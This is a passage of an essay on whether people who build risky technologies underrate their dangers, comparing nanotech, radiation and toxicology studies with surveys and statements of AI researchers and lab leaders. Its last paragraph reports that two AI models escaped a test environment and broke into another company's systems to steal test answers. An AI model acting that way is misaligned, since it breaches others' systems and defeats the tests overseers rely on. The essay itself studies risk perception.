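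In a 2007 study, Powell interviewed 20 scientists. Those who developed nanomaterials generally saw little or no risk in them, while those who studied health effects thought they might pose new risks, according to Johansson and Boholm's *Scientists' Understandings of Risk of Nanomaterials* (2017). Johansson spent two years in Swedish and Californian laboratories, where he interviewed 74 nanoscientists and 29 toxicologists. Both groups followed the same kinds of safety protocol, written for larger particles, and differed only in how they talked about risk.

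The engineers rarely mentioned risks. One told Johansson that he didn't worry about them at all because he trusted the administration to handle them. Several spoke of their materials with affection, and one compared them to babies who need educating. The toxicologists, who watched nanoparticles kill cells, found the danger much easier to imagine. One of them put a sample of nanoclay, an ingredient of paint and toothpaste, under an electron microscope and saw sharp needles. The toxicologist had not worn a mask at first but now did.

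Awareness of a risk does not always change behavior. *Expert Views on Regulatory Preparedness*, a paper on nanotechnology, cites surveys in which industry leaders described high uncertainty and risk but said they did not follow cautious health and safety practices.

### Radiation

Research on nuclear risk suggests that scientists' field and employer each separately affect how much danger they see. *Politics and Scientific Expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers. Life scientists saw more danger in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, scientists at universities or in state and local government saw more danger than those working as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private research laboratories. Commercial interest can't be the whole explanation, because the federal scientists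 had no product to sell.

The groups also disagreed about whether society may impose risks on people without their consent. Life scientists strongly opposed this, and opinion also varied by employer. Practitioners may therefore differ from others in how much risk to strangers they tolerate, as well as in how large they believe the risk is.

In *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards*, Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006) asked scientists how very small doses of radiation affect cancer rates, a question the data had not settled. In the threshold model, doses below a certain level do almost no harm. In the linear model, half the dose causes half the harm, however small the dose. In the supralinear model, small doses do more harm than the linear model predicts. Each scientist chose the model they thought most likely to be correct, and then the model regulators should assume when setting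 safety standards.

Of 872 scientists at American national laboratories, 70.2% thought the threshold model was the most likely, compared with 47.7% of 865 scientists in the Union of Concerned Scientists, an organisation that has often criticised nuclear policy. But the two groups were about equally cautious. Excluding those who did not know, 53.1% of the laboratory scientists and 50.2% of the Union's members wanted regulators to assume a more dangerous model than the one they believed. Fewer than 1% of either group wanted regulators to assume a safer one.

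The laboratory scientists therefore resemble Ada more than Ben. They saw less danger than the critics did but were just as willing to allow that they might be wrong. They still chose laxer standards because they started from a more hopeful belief. The linear model was their most common choice for regulation, while the Union's members divided almost evenly between the linear and supralinear models.

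Researchers can seldom check practitioners' beliefs against a correct answer, but here they partly can. In 2005 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the evidence and concluded that the case for the linear model had become stronger, although uncertainties remained. By that standard, the most common belief in both groups was too optimistic, and more of the laboratory scientists held it.

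Neither the builders of a hazardous technology nor its critics are a neutral sample. People who worry about nuclear power are more likely to join the Union of Concerned Scientists, and people who don't are presumably more likely to work at a weapons laboratory. A gap between the two groups' views therefore doesn't show which group attracted people with unusual beliefs. Toxicologists and regulators may also have chosen their work because they were already worried.

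*Risk perception among nuclear power plant personnel*, a Finnish study of 428 employees at one plant, found that they considered a serious nuclear accident less likely than the general public did. Employees who thought an accident more likely were less committed to their employer. If less committed employees are also more likely to resign, the staff's average estimate of the risk will gradually fall, even if no one changes their mind.

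The same correlation could arise in other ways. *Perceived nuclear risk, organizational commitment, and appraisals of management*, another study of plant staff, found that people who trusted top management more also thought the plant was safer. Workers may come to doubt the managers' safety record after falling out with them, or stop trusting them after discovering a safety problem.

### Toxicologists reading the same tests

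Toxicologists often have to judge from tests on animals whether a chemical will harm people. Researchers in three countries asked them whether we can be reasonably sure that a chemical will cause cancer in humans if a study finds that it causes cancer in animals. The table gives the percentage who agreed.

| Country and number surveyed | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (170) | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
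| Canada (150) | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| Britain (312) | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |

In *Intuitive Toxicology*, a short version of their 1992 article on the American survey, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic called the difference an "affiliation bias". A survey of opinions can't establish bias, because it can't show whose opinion is correct. The gap is much smaller outside the United States. The Canadian groups had only 37 to 60 members each, and the British survey had about 116 toxicologists in industry and 82 in universities, so chance alone could have produced either gap. All three surveys found a difference in the same direction, which is better evidence than the Canadian or British figures alone.

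*Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) reports that 51.7% of British industrial toxicologists agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, compared with 36.9% of academics. But when the question specified that a test had found cancer in animals, industrial toxicologists were less willing than academics to trust the result. Their agreement was 22 percentage points lower than on the general question, while that of academics was slightly higher.

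The drop in agreement among industry toxicologists could be resistance to evidence that might hurt their employers, but they may also know the limits of animal studies better than academics do. These studies often use enormous doses, and 85.5% of British toxicologists thought that the studies overestimate the risk to humans because some effects occur only at high doses. Agreement also dropped, by 15 points, among government toxicologists, who had no product to defend.

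Gender may also explain part of the gap. Women made up 38.1% of the British academic toxicologists but 22.9% of those in industry, and women were more likely than men to rate 27 of 29 hazards as moderate or high. In *Intuitive Toxicology II*, their paper on the Canadian survey, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues add that industrial toxicologists did more product testing and academics more research. They conclude that the effect of affiliation is reliable, but that only research designed to identify its causes could do so.

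### Biologists and dangerous viruses

Some virologists alter viruses to learn what would make them more dangerous, which is one kind of gain-of-function research. This is the closest parallel to frontier AI among the fields discussed here, because an altered virus that escaped could start a pandemic. *Virology under the Microscope*, a defence of the field by virologists, argues that the vast majority of virology experiments could not make a virus more likely to cause a pandemic, and that several layers of regulation cover those that could. It also accepts that the risks of some experiments outweigh the benefits. In *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues (2023) report that a workshop of scientists with varied opinions found that research on infectious agents is necessary and that the disputed experiments are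 a very small part of biology.

These documents can't show what virologists as a whole believe, because the people who write defences of their field are self-selected. The defenders do accept outside review, however, and their case for the safety of their work depends partly on it.

Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025), in *Unmet Expectations*, surveyed 127 researchers at an American university who directly manipulate DNA or RNA in living things or viruses. Asked how much harm their own laboratory could do if people were careless, 71 of the 91 who answered chose "no harm at all" or "a small amount". These answers may well be accurate, because nearly all the participants worked with low-risk organisms. Only four worked at the second-highest level of biological containment, and none at the highest.

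Survey participants also said how often a typical scientist in their field should consider each kind of risk, and how often they did so themselves. Of the 24 students, postdocs and other non-faculty staff who answered about deliberate misuse, only one considered it as often as they thought a typical scientist should. Their most common answer was that they had never considered it. About 70% of participants had attended training on laboratory accidents, but only 13% had attended training on misuse. Low concern in a profession can therefore reflect a lack of attention rather than a judgment that the risk is small. That explanation doesn't fit the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, who discussed catastrophe before starting their companies, but it may fit some of the people they hired.

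### When insiders worry more than the public

Practitioners sometimes worry more about their field's risks than the public does. In 2007 Dietram Scheufele and colleagues compared 363 leading American nanotechnology scientists and engineers with a national sample of the public. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nanotech's health, environment impacts worry scientists*, more than 30% of the scientists thought the technology might endanger human health, compared with 20% of the public. Pollution worried 20% of the scientists and 15% of the public. The public was more concerned than the scientists about lost privacy and lost jobs. Scheufele explained that the scientists were worried because nobody had done the research, not because they knew of problems.

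This is an exception to the simple claim that people who choose a field underrate its dangers. It is hard to dismiss as a peculiarity of the sample, because Beaudrie and colleagues chose their developers by much the same method and found them to be the least worried experts. Both results can be true because this one compares developers with the public, and the other compares them with other experts. The public had barely heard of nanotechnology in 2007, and people seldom worry about the health effects of something they have never heard of. Developers knew enough to see open questions, but they worried less than the experts whose job was to answer them.

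A lab employee who worries more about AI than the average citizen does may still worry less than other informed people, and only the comparison with informed people is relevant to self-selection.

Much of the older research compared experts with the public, and it is less conclusive than its reputation suggests. Rowe and Wright (2001) reviewed nine such studies in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* and found little evidence that experts judge risks differently from the public, or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and social and demographic differences between the groups could explain the results of the later ones. In *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe could name only one earlier study that had tested accuracy. In that study, a mixed group of 15 experts estimated annual deaths more accurately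 than lay people did.

Rowe and Wright's critique doesn't account for every difference between experts and the public. Neil and colleagues asked whether someone exposed to a chemical that can cause cancer will probably get cancer. Fewer than half of the public in Portland, Oregon, and fewer than a quarter in a national sample, recognised that this does not follow. In the British survey, 90.7% of toxicologists did. Age and gender could hardly explain so large a gap, and on this question the experts are right. The critique does undermine the assumption that people who know more about a subject estimate its risks more accurately. AI builders rely on that assumption when they ask outsiders to trust their confidence.

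### Four explanations of the gap

Developers may see less risk than assessors because optimists choose to become developers, developers know more, their work changes their minds, or they mean something different by "risk".

If people choose jobs to suit their existing beliefs, people in different jobs should also differ on subjects unrelated to their work. Beaudrie and colleagues found some evidence of this when they had people rate ten hazards other than nanomaterials, including vaccines, food additives and nuclear power. Those who saw more danger in these also saw more in nanomaterials (a correlation of 0.48), and the researchers think the groups differ because of attitudes characteristic of each group. Making carbon nanotubes is unlikely to change anyone's opinion of food additives, so people probably bring at least part of this general attitude to the job. Years of training in toxicology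 may also make people look for harm everywhere.

Knowledge can raise or lower estimates of risk. Developers know best how a material behaves, but toxicologists know best what it does to a living cell, so someone who builds a technology may know a great deal about it and still lack the knowledge relevant to its dangers. In the British survey, toxicologists who had spent more years on experiments, or who often worked with animals, tended to see stronger evidence that a test chemical caused cancer, though the correlations were weak (0.19 and 0.16).

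The clearest evidence that working in a field changes how people judge its risks comes from Johansson's fieldwork, particularly the toxicologist who started wearing a mask after seeing the needles, although the toxicologist had also learned something about the danger. Education can influence people's judgment without teaching them about the danger. Johansson and Boholm describe research by Emily York, who found that nanoengineering courses introduce toxicology as a separate field. She concluded that the engineers therefore treat risk assessment as part of someone else's discipline.

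The engineers whom Johansson met often thought of danger as accidents that happen when people break the rules. The toxicologists thought in terms of the dose, size and shape of particles, and some of them got angry when people asked whether nanomaterials in general were dangerous. If nobody has studied a material, one person may call the risk low because no harm has been found, and another may call it high because nobody has looked. But different ideas of risk probably don't explain everything. The three groups that Beaudrie and colleagues surveyed ranked the 14 situations in much the same order, so they seem to have had roughly the same thing in mind.

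### Studies that could tell the explanations apart

A study that followed students into their careers could measure who drops out of AI and separate the beliefs people held before starting work from changes that came later. Suppose students rate the danger of a technology from 0 to 100. Those who later develop it average 40, and those who later assess it average 50. Ten years later, the developers average 30 and the assessors 55. Of the final 25-point gap, 10 points existed before anyone started work and 15 appeared afterwards.

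Departures could account for part of the later change. If the developers still in the field after ten years had averaged 35 as students, half of the developers' ten-point drop would have come from more worried colleagues leaving and the other half from people changing their minds.

Comparing younger and older practitioners is easier than following the same people over time. Beaudrie and colleagues found that recent graduates saw slightly more risk in nanomaterials than people who had earned their degrees earlier. Experience may have reassured the older scientists, the worried ones may have left the field, or universities may have started to teach more about the dangers. Researchers could distinguish these explanations only by following the same people.

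To isolate the effect of the workplace on how people judge risk, researchers would need people assigned to workplaces by chance. A government that trains scientists could assign them by lot to a year in an industrial laboratory or a regulator's office, and survey both groups before and after. The lottery would make the two groups similar at the start, so any later difference would be due to the placement. Researchers still would not know whether the placement had taught people something true or had only made them loyal to their hosts.

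Slovic and his colleagues partly tested whether differences in knowledge explain disagreement among toxicologists in Canada and Britain. They gave each toxicologist the same summary of four studies of an unnamed chemical in male and female rats and mice. If people disagreed only because they had different information, they should now have agreed, but only eight in each country reached the same four conclusions as the expert panel that had originally judged the studies. Toxicologists who generally saw more risk in the world were more likely to think the chemical caused cancer in humans, but the correlations were only 0.19 in Canada and 0.14 in Britain. General attitudes influenced how people read the evidence, but most of the disagreement must have come from something else.

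Barke and colleagues asked one question about what is likely to be true of radiation and another about what a regulator should assume. Researchers who ask both questions can tell whether two people disagree about the facts or about how careful to be. Barke and colleagues mention selection, peer influence and an organisation's interests as possible reasons why its members think alike, but their survey could not separate these explanations.

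### What carries over to AI

Frontier AI also has people who build systems and people who look for the harm they could do. If the pattern in nanotechnology holds, staff at the UK AI Security Institute would probably be more worried about a model than the engineers who trained it, even after both had seen the same test results. Surveys of AI researchers can test parts of this comparison, but differences in gender, age and specialty complicate the results, as they do in the older research. The gap may be larger or smaller in AI than in nanotechnology, since other fields give reasons to expect both stronger and weaker selection.

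An engineer who fears nanotubes can wear a mask and keep the job, but AI developers have no equivalent protection against an AI that escapes human control. Selection could therefore be stronger in AI than in nanotechnology. However, some people enter AI because they worry about its risks, which could make selection weaker. Few people enter the older fields for that reason.

Assessors in the older fields were also more independent. In the survey by Beaudrie and colleagues, 89% of the health scientists worked at universities and 97% of the regulators worked for the government. Their worries could influence decisions because regulators have legal powers that developers lack. Frontier labs largely judge their own models, so a similar difference of opinion would matter more in AI.

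Experience corrects mistaken confidence better in some occupations than in others. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) explains that weather forecasters give accurate probabilities partly because they make many forecasts and soon learn whether it rained. Experience is not enough without attention to the results. Blackjack dealers, who see thousands of hands a week, were no better than other people at judging how often certain hands occur. People's own actions can also hide their mistakes. A waiter who gives poor service because he expects a poor tip will often get one. A lab that holds back a model it considers dangerous will never find out whether the model would have done harm.

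Catastrophe from AI is an extreme case because it would happen at most once, and nobody could use the result to improve their estimates. The older hazards mostly harmed particular groups, such as workers who inhaled fibres or people who lived near a damaged reactor, and the survivors could count the injured and change the rules. Even if nanomaterial developers are too optimistic by a few points on a scale, regulators can withdraw a cosmetic when people start to fall ill. The same error by lab leaders about human extinction would harm everyone, including the people who had judged the risk correctly.

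## What surveys of AI researchers show

If people who see little danger in AI are more likely to build it, we would expect researchers in companies to worry less than researchers in universities. Several surveys allow that comparison, but none sampled frontier labs at random or recorded what people believed before they chose an employer.

### The greatest worries of 4,000 researchers

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London study, is probably the largest survey. The researchers invited almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers to take part in the summer of 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked people to name, in their own words, the one thing that most worried them about AI, and 3,718 did. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). Only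 3.4% named existential risk, and 4% named the problem of keeping AI under control and in line with human values.

Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about the same share of respondents named existential risk in industry as in universities. This is weak evidence against the idea that companies attract people with unusually little fear of extinction. Only 3.4% of all respondents named existential risk, and fewer than a quarter worked outside universities and research organisations, so the true share in industry could easily be as low as 2% or as high as 5%.

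A person's greatest worry is also a poor guide to their risk estimate. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may still name fraud as their greatest worry because scammers are already using AI, while a colleague who gives extinction a 0.1% chance may name extinction because nothing else would be as bad. Only the colleague would count towards the 3.4%, despite giving an estimate a hundred times lower.

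O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately chose an open question. They object that surveys that collect probabilities treat researchers as having privileged access to the future, and hide how uncertain and varied their opinions are. This is a fair objection to using the answers as forecasts. But studying self-selection requires knowing what researchers believed when they decided where to work, whether or not their estimates were any good, and a ranking of worries doesn't reveal that.

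### Estimates of catastrophe

AI Impacts asked AI researchers for probabilities in 2022 and again, on a larger scale, in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers in the 2023 survey estimated the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Another question asked how things would turn out if AI came to outperform people at every task. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. The 38% figure is compatible with the 3.4% in the London survey, because many people can take a danger seriously without ranking it first.

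The mean is far above the median because some researchers gave very high answers. If the estimates follow a bell curve in log-odds, as in the earlier examples, a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% imply a standard deviation of about 2.4. With that much disagreement, even weak sorting has a noticeable effect. If the correlation between optimism and inclination to build were only 0.2, as in the nanomaterials example, the tenth of researchers most inclined to build would typically put the risk at 2.2%, compared with the overall median of 5%.

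The real effect is probably smaller. Some of the spread must come from people who first thought of a number when they took the survey, and that number can't have influenced their earlier choice of career.

Later papers usually quote these results for all researchers together. The pooled figures show that informed people disagree enormously, which the self-selection argument requires, but they can't show whether people who build frontier AI are more optimistic than other researchers. The figures are also dated, but *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still used the 2023 answers as its benchmark when it asked 241 AI models the same question.

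*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a 2026 survey of experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Answers like these could help test for self-selection if researchers separated them by employer.

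### Companies and universities

The best published comparison by employer is the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Pew surveyed 1,013 experts who had written papers for or spoken at one or more of 21 AI conferences. About two-thirds worked at a college or university and a fifth at a private company.

| Answer | Companies | Universities |
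|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 54% | 45% |
| More concerned than excited | 12% | 15% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 50% | 61% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 39% | 60% |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI effectively | 48% | 56% |

Company experts were somewhat more enthusiastic and trusted companies much more. Self-selection, the influence of working at a company, and inside knowledge could each explain the difference in trust. About two in five company experts still lacked confidence in the industry that employed them. Like Cora, some of them may think their employer is safer than its rivals.

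In the London survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name jobs (9% against 7%) or hype (7% against 4%) as their greatest worry. Worrying about hype could be a reason to think talk of catastrophe is overdone.

These results describe companies in general, and most companies that use or study AI aren't frontier labs. In a sample of 200 company experts, 20 might work at one. If all 20 had confidence in the industry and 43% of the other 180 did not, the share without confidence would be 39%, the same as Pew found. Lab staff could therefore hold very different views from other company researchers without anyone being able to tell from these results.

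### Safety researchers stand apart

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports safety researchers' answers separately from those of other experts. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. The groups were small, and the published percentages are consistent with 57 academics, 14 people in industry and 8 safety researchers. Some participants did not state a career. Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the table gives each group's average.

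| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

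Academics and people in industry gave similar answers, and the small differences between them could easily be due to chance, since only 14 respondents worked in industry. The safety researchers were more than a point below the academics on the first three statements. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship for people who want to work on AI safety, which presumably attracts people who are already worried. The clearest sorting by belief in this survey is therefore between safety research and other AI work, whether in academia or industry.

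Field also asked when humanity should build AGI, defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". People in industry were divided, and 36% of them, about five people, preferred rapid development. Field found little agreement within or between the career groups.

Participants who knew more about safety research tended to be more concerned. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Participants more familiar with instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival, were less inclined to agree that the risks are overstated. This correlation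 was weak (−0.23) and accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research. But people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so the concern may have come first. In a small test within the survey, participants read a short text, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and then rated the statements again. Their opinions hardly changed. A few minutes of reading can't match the effect of years of study, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they read the arguments.

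Academics and engineers knew more than the safety researchers about difficult machine-learning concepts but less about the concepts used to discuss catastrophe, which bears on the builders' claim to superior knowledge. Nanomaterial makers and toxicologists differ in what they know in much the same way.

### Researchers who think AGI is inevitable

In the London survey, 51% of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. O'Donovan and colleagues found that those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Among them, 5% also named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who did not think AGI was inevitable.

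The two results may describe different people. The 5% who fear extinction may want to slow down, and all the enthusiasm for speed may come from the other 95%. In that case, none of the respondents would be like Cora, who fears the technology but wants to press on because someone will build it anyway. The data should include roughly 90 people who fear extinction, enough for a rough check of how many of them also want to go fast.

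"Inevitable" is also ambiguous. Someone might mean that AGI is technically possible and will arrive one day, whether or not they think one person's refusal to build it would make a difference. The survey didn't define AGI either. The result fits Cora's reasoning, but to test for that reasoning, a survey would have to ask people what they think would happen if they, or their employer, stopped.

The direction of influence is uncertain here too, since a person who is excited by AGI and wants it soon may find it easy to believe that nobody could prevent it.

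### Researchers and the public

AI experts are far more hopeful about AI than the public is. McClain and colleagues also surveyed 5,410 American adults, and found that 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 56% of experts. Only 24% of the public thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 76% of experts.

Gender explains a little of the gap between experts and the public. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect, and 74% of the experts were men. If half had been women, the overall figure for experts would have been about 50%, and the gap would have been about 33 points instead of 39.

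Researchers and the public disagree much less about harm. In the London survey, researchers and the British public picked the same three leading harms from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share among the public. Pew found that about two-thirds of the public and 70% of experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and that majorities of both feared the government would regulate AI too little. Job losses, however, highly concerned 56% of the public and 25% of experts.

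People who agree about the danger of AI may still make different decisions about building it because they expect different benefits. If Cora came to expect twice as much from success, for example, the highest risk she would accept would rise from 4.8% to 9.1%, even though she feared AI as much as before. Enthusiasm about benefits may therefore draw people into AI by raising their risk tolerance, and this effect would not show up in answers to questions about danger alone.

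As with nanotechnology, though, comparing experts with the public does not test for self-selection, because the two groups also differ in their experience with AI. When Pew surveyed them in 2024, almost all the experts had used a chatbot, while most American adults never had.

### Who expects human-level AI soon

The one published analysis that tries to measure selection in AI, by AI Impacts, compares predictions of when advanced AI will arrive. It found a two-decade gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, which expertise might explain. It also found a wider gap, perhaps several decades, between AI researchers and people outside the field, but that finding rested on small and ambiguous samples. Futurists were slightly more optimistic than even the AGI researchers. Since futurists mostly write about technology and don't build it, hope of rapid progress seems to draw people into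 commentary as well as research.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports a similar divide among 25 researchers interviewed in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs and four had previously done so. Those at the labs mostly saw a clear path to AI that could do AI research by itself, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome.

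The participants offered several explanations. Some at the labs said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join them. One said that people inside the labs had repeatedly watched objections to rapid progress fail. An academic said that anyone who raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that labs have reasons to exaggerate because they depend on investors. These explanations are compatible. For example, a student who believes in AGI might find their department unwelcoming, move to a lab, and become more confident there as the models improve.

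The lab researchers believed in rapid progress but were still worried about its risks. Twenty of the 25 participants called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and those who showed little concern were mostly academics. At least in this small group, selection for belief in AGI seems to have brought the labs people who take its dangers more seriously than many professors do.

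Expertise also looks like a better explanation of early forecasts than it once did. In a 2026 survey of American national security practitioners, the median participant expected AGI-like systems in 2032. Few of them build AI, yet they now hold a view that used to distinguish AGI specialists. If those specialists saw sooner than others how fast AI would improve, foresight explains part of the two-decade gap.

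### Two questions for developers

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners, 87% of whom had served in the US government. The survey, conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, included two questions that would be very useful to ask AI developers. One was how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe by 2050. The other was how high a probability of such a catastrophe society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI.

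Twenty-six percent of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. The most common limit on acceptable risk was less than 1%, chosen by 35%, while 12% would accept 20% or more and 24% were too uncertain to set a limit. Only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions.

| Estimated risk compared with acceptable risk | Share of the 56 |
|---|---|
| In a higher range | 45% |
| In the same range | 16% |
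| In a lower range | 39% |

The think tank's headline is that 61% judged the risk to be at or above their own limit, but the safer figure is 45%, or about 25 people. The 61% is true only of the ranges. A person who put the risk at 1% and would accept 4% counts as "at" the limit if both numbers fall in the same range of 1% to 5%, even though the risk is well below that person's limit.

There are other reasons for caution. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks, so people who care about AI policy are probably overrepresented. The Future of Life Institute, which wants governments to treat AI risk as a priority, supported the work. The comparison leaves out about half of the participants, and those who can put a number on an acceptable risk of catastrophe may think differently from those who can't. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back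 Seat* (2026) explains that catastrophe meant at least 10 million deaths, which humanity would survive. Answers can vary widely depending on which disaster the question describes. Most participants chose a probability below 1% for extinction within fifty years, but their median estimate was 33% for AI operating outside human control within ten years.

The design could still distinguish people like Ada from people like Ben. None of the surveys of AI researchers discussed here asks for both an estimate and a limit. For developers, the survey should ask for the limit they would apply to their own work as well as the one they would set for society, since the two may differ. It should also ask how large they think the risk would be if their lab stopped and its rivals continued. The clearest sign that a developer is following Cora's reasoning would be a risk estimate that exceeds her own limit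 but is lower than her estimate for that scenario.

### What a better survey would need

The most useful missing evidence is a random sample of frontier lab staff, with a record of what they believed before they joined. Random sampling matters because most people don't answer surveys. The response rate was about 8% in the London survey, 10% in Field's and 12% among Pew's experts. If 300 of a lab's 1,000 employees are worried about catastrophe, and worried people are twice as likely to reply (20% against 10%), 60 worried and 70 unworried employees will answer. About 46% of respondents will then be worried, compared with 30% of all staff. If worried employees were afraid to reply, the survey would instead underestimate the share who are worried.

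If estimates were as scattered as in 2023, a survey of about 130 lab staff and 130 comparable researchers elsewhere would detect the weak selection in the earlier example four times out of five. Reaching the right people would be harder. Labs know who works for them, but an outsider who builds a list from published papers, as the London team did, will miss staff who don't publish. O'Donovan and colleagues expect it to become harder to hear from researchers as AI research moves into companies with an interest in secrecy. The survey would also need to distinguish executives from engineers, because an average of the whole staff would hide the leaders' views.

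It is harder to learn what lab employees believed before they joined. If asked now, they may misremember their earlier views in ways that suit their present job. Older surveys could help. Some of the 2,778 researchers who took part in the 2023 survey have probably joined frontier labs since, and if the organisers kept contact details and participants agreed, they could ask the same questions again. The 2023 answers would show whether the people who later joined labs were already more hopeful than those who stayed in universities.

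The second round of answers would also need a comparison group, because AI has changed so much since 2023 that almost everyone has had reason to reconsider their estimates. If new lab staff had lowered theirs only slightly, from 5% to 4%, while similar researchers in universities had raised theirs from 5% to 10%, working at a lab could have had a large effect.

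## What lab leaders and staff say about the danger

No survey has sampled frontier lab staff at random, but many of them, including several leaders, have said publicly how dangerous they think AI is. Their statements are the strongest evidence against the simple claim that people build AI because they think it is safe.

### The probabilities they give

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collects estimates from Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI. It also includes one from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* adds Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

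| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | 2025 |
| Musk | Up to 20% | Human extinction | Before September 2026 |
| Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | 2023 or later |
| Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade | September 2026 |
| Nanda | At least 10% | Human extinction | September 2026 |

These numbers are not directly comparable. Amodei's phrase could cover disasters that humanity would survive, so his estimate of catastrophe may be well below 25%. Hubinger's estimate covers only the next ten years. A number's meaning can also change as people repeat it. Axios gives Hinton's 10–20% as the chance of extinction, while *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives it as the chance of "AI-driven catastrophe".

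Other leaders are harder to place in such a table. Shane Legg's early answer of "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" covered only the first year after AI roughly matched people. His fellow DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis proposed in July 2026 that a standards body should test new models before release, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The proposal suggests that he is concerned, but not how much. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, said he expected humanity to lose control permanently if it built superintelligence without more robust alignment. Turning this into a risk estimate would require knowing how likely he thinks humanity is to build it that way. If he gave that a 30% chance, and "expect" meant 70%, his estimate would be 21%.

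Lab leaders and staff who give numbers in public seem to be more worried than most AI researchers. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%. On a bell curve fitted to the survey's median and mean, an estimate of 10% is higher than about 62% of researchers' answers, and 25% is higher than about 78%. The comparison is rough because AI has advanced a great deal since 2023 and the questions differed.

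The heads of the big technology companies have tended to be more relaxed about AI than the founders of the frontier labs. In 2018 Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. The same year Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told an interviewer that he had never worried about the technology, and compared it to a microwave oven. Microsoft and Amazon are major investors in OpenAI and Anthropic, and Nvidia supplies the industry's chips. People with low risk estimates may be easier to find among the investors and suppliers than among the founders. If so, the labs' dependence on outside money and chips is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because the people who could withhold them see little reason to.

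### The statement of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that once AI automates AI research, its capabilities might grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The statement had 1,324 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test.

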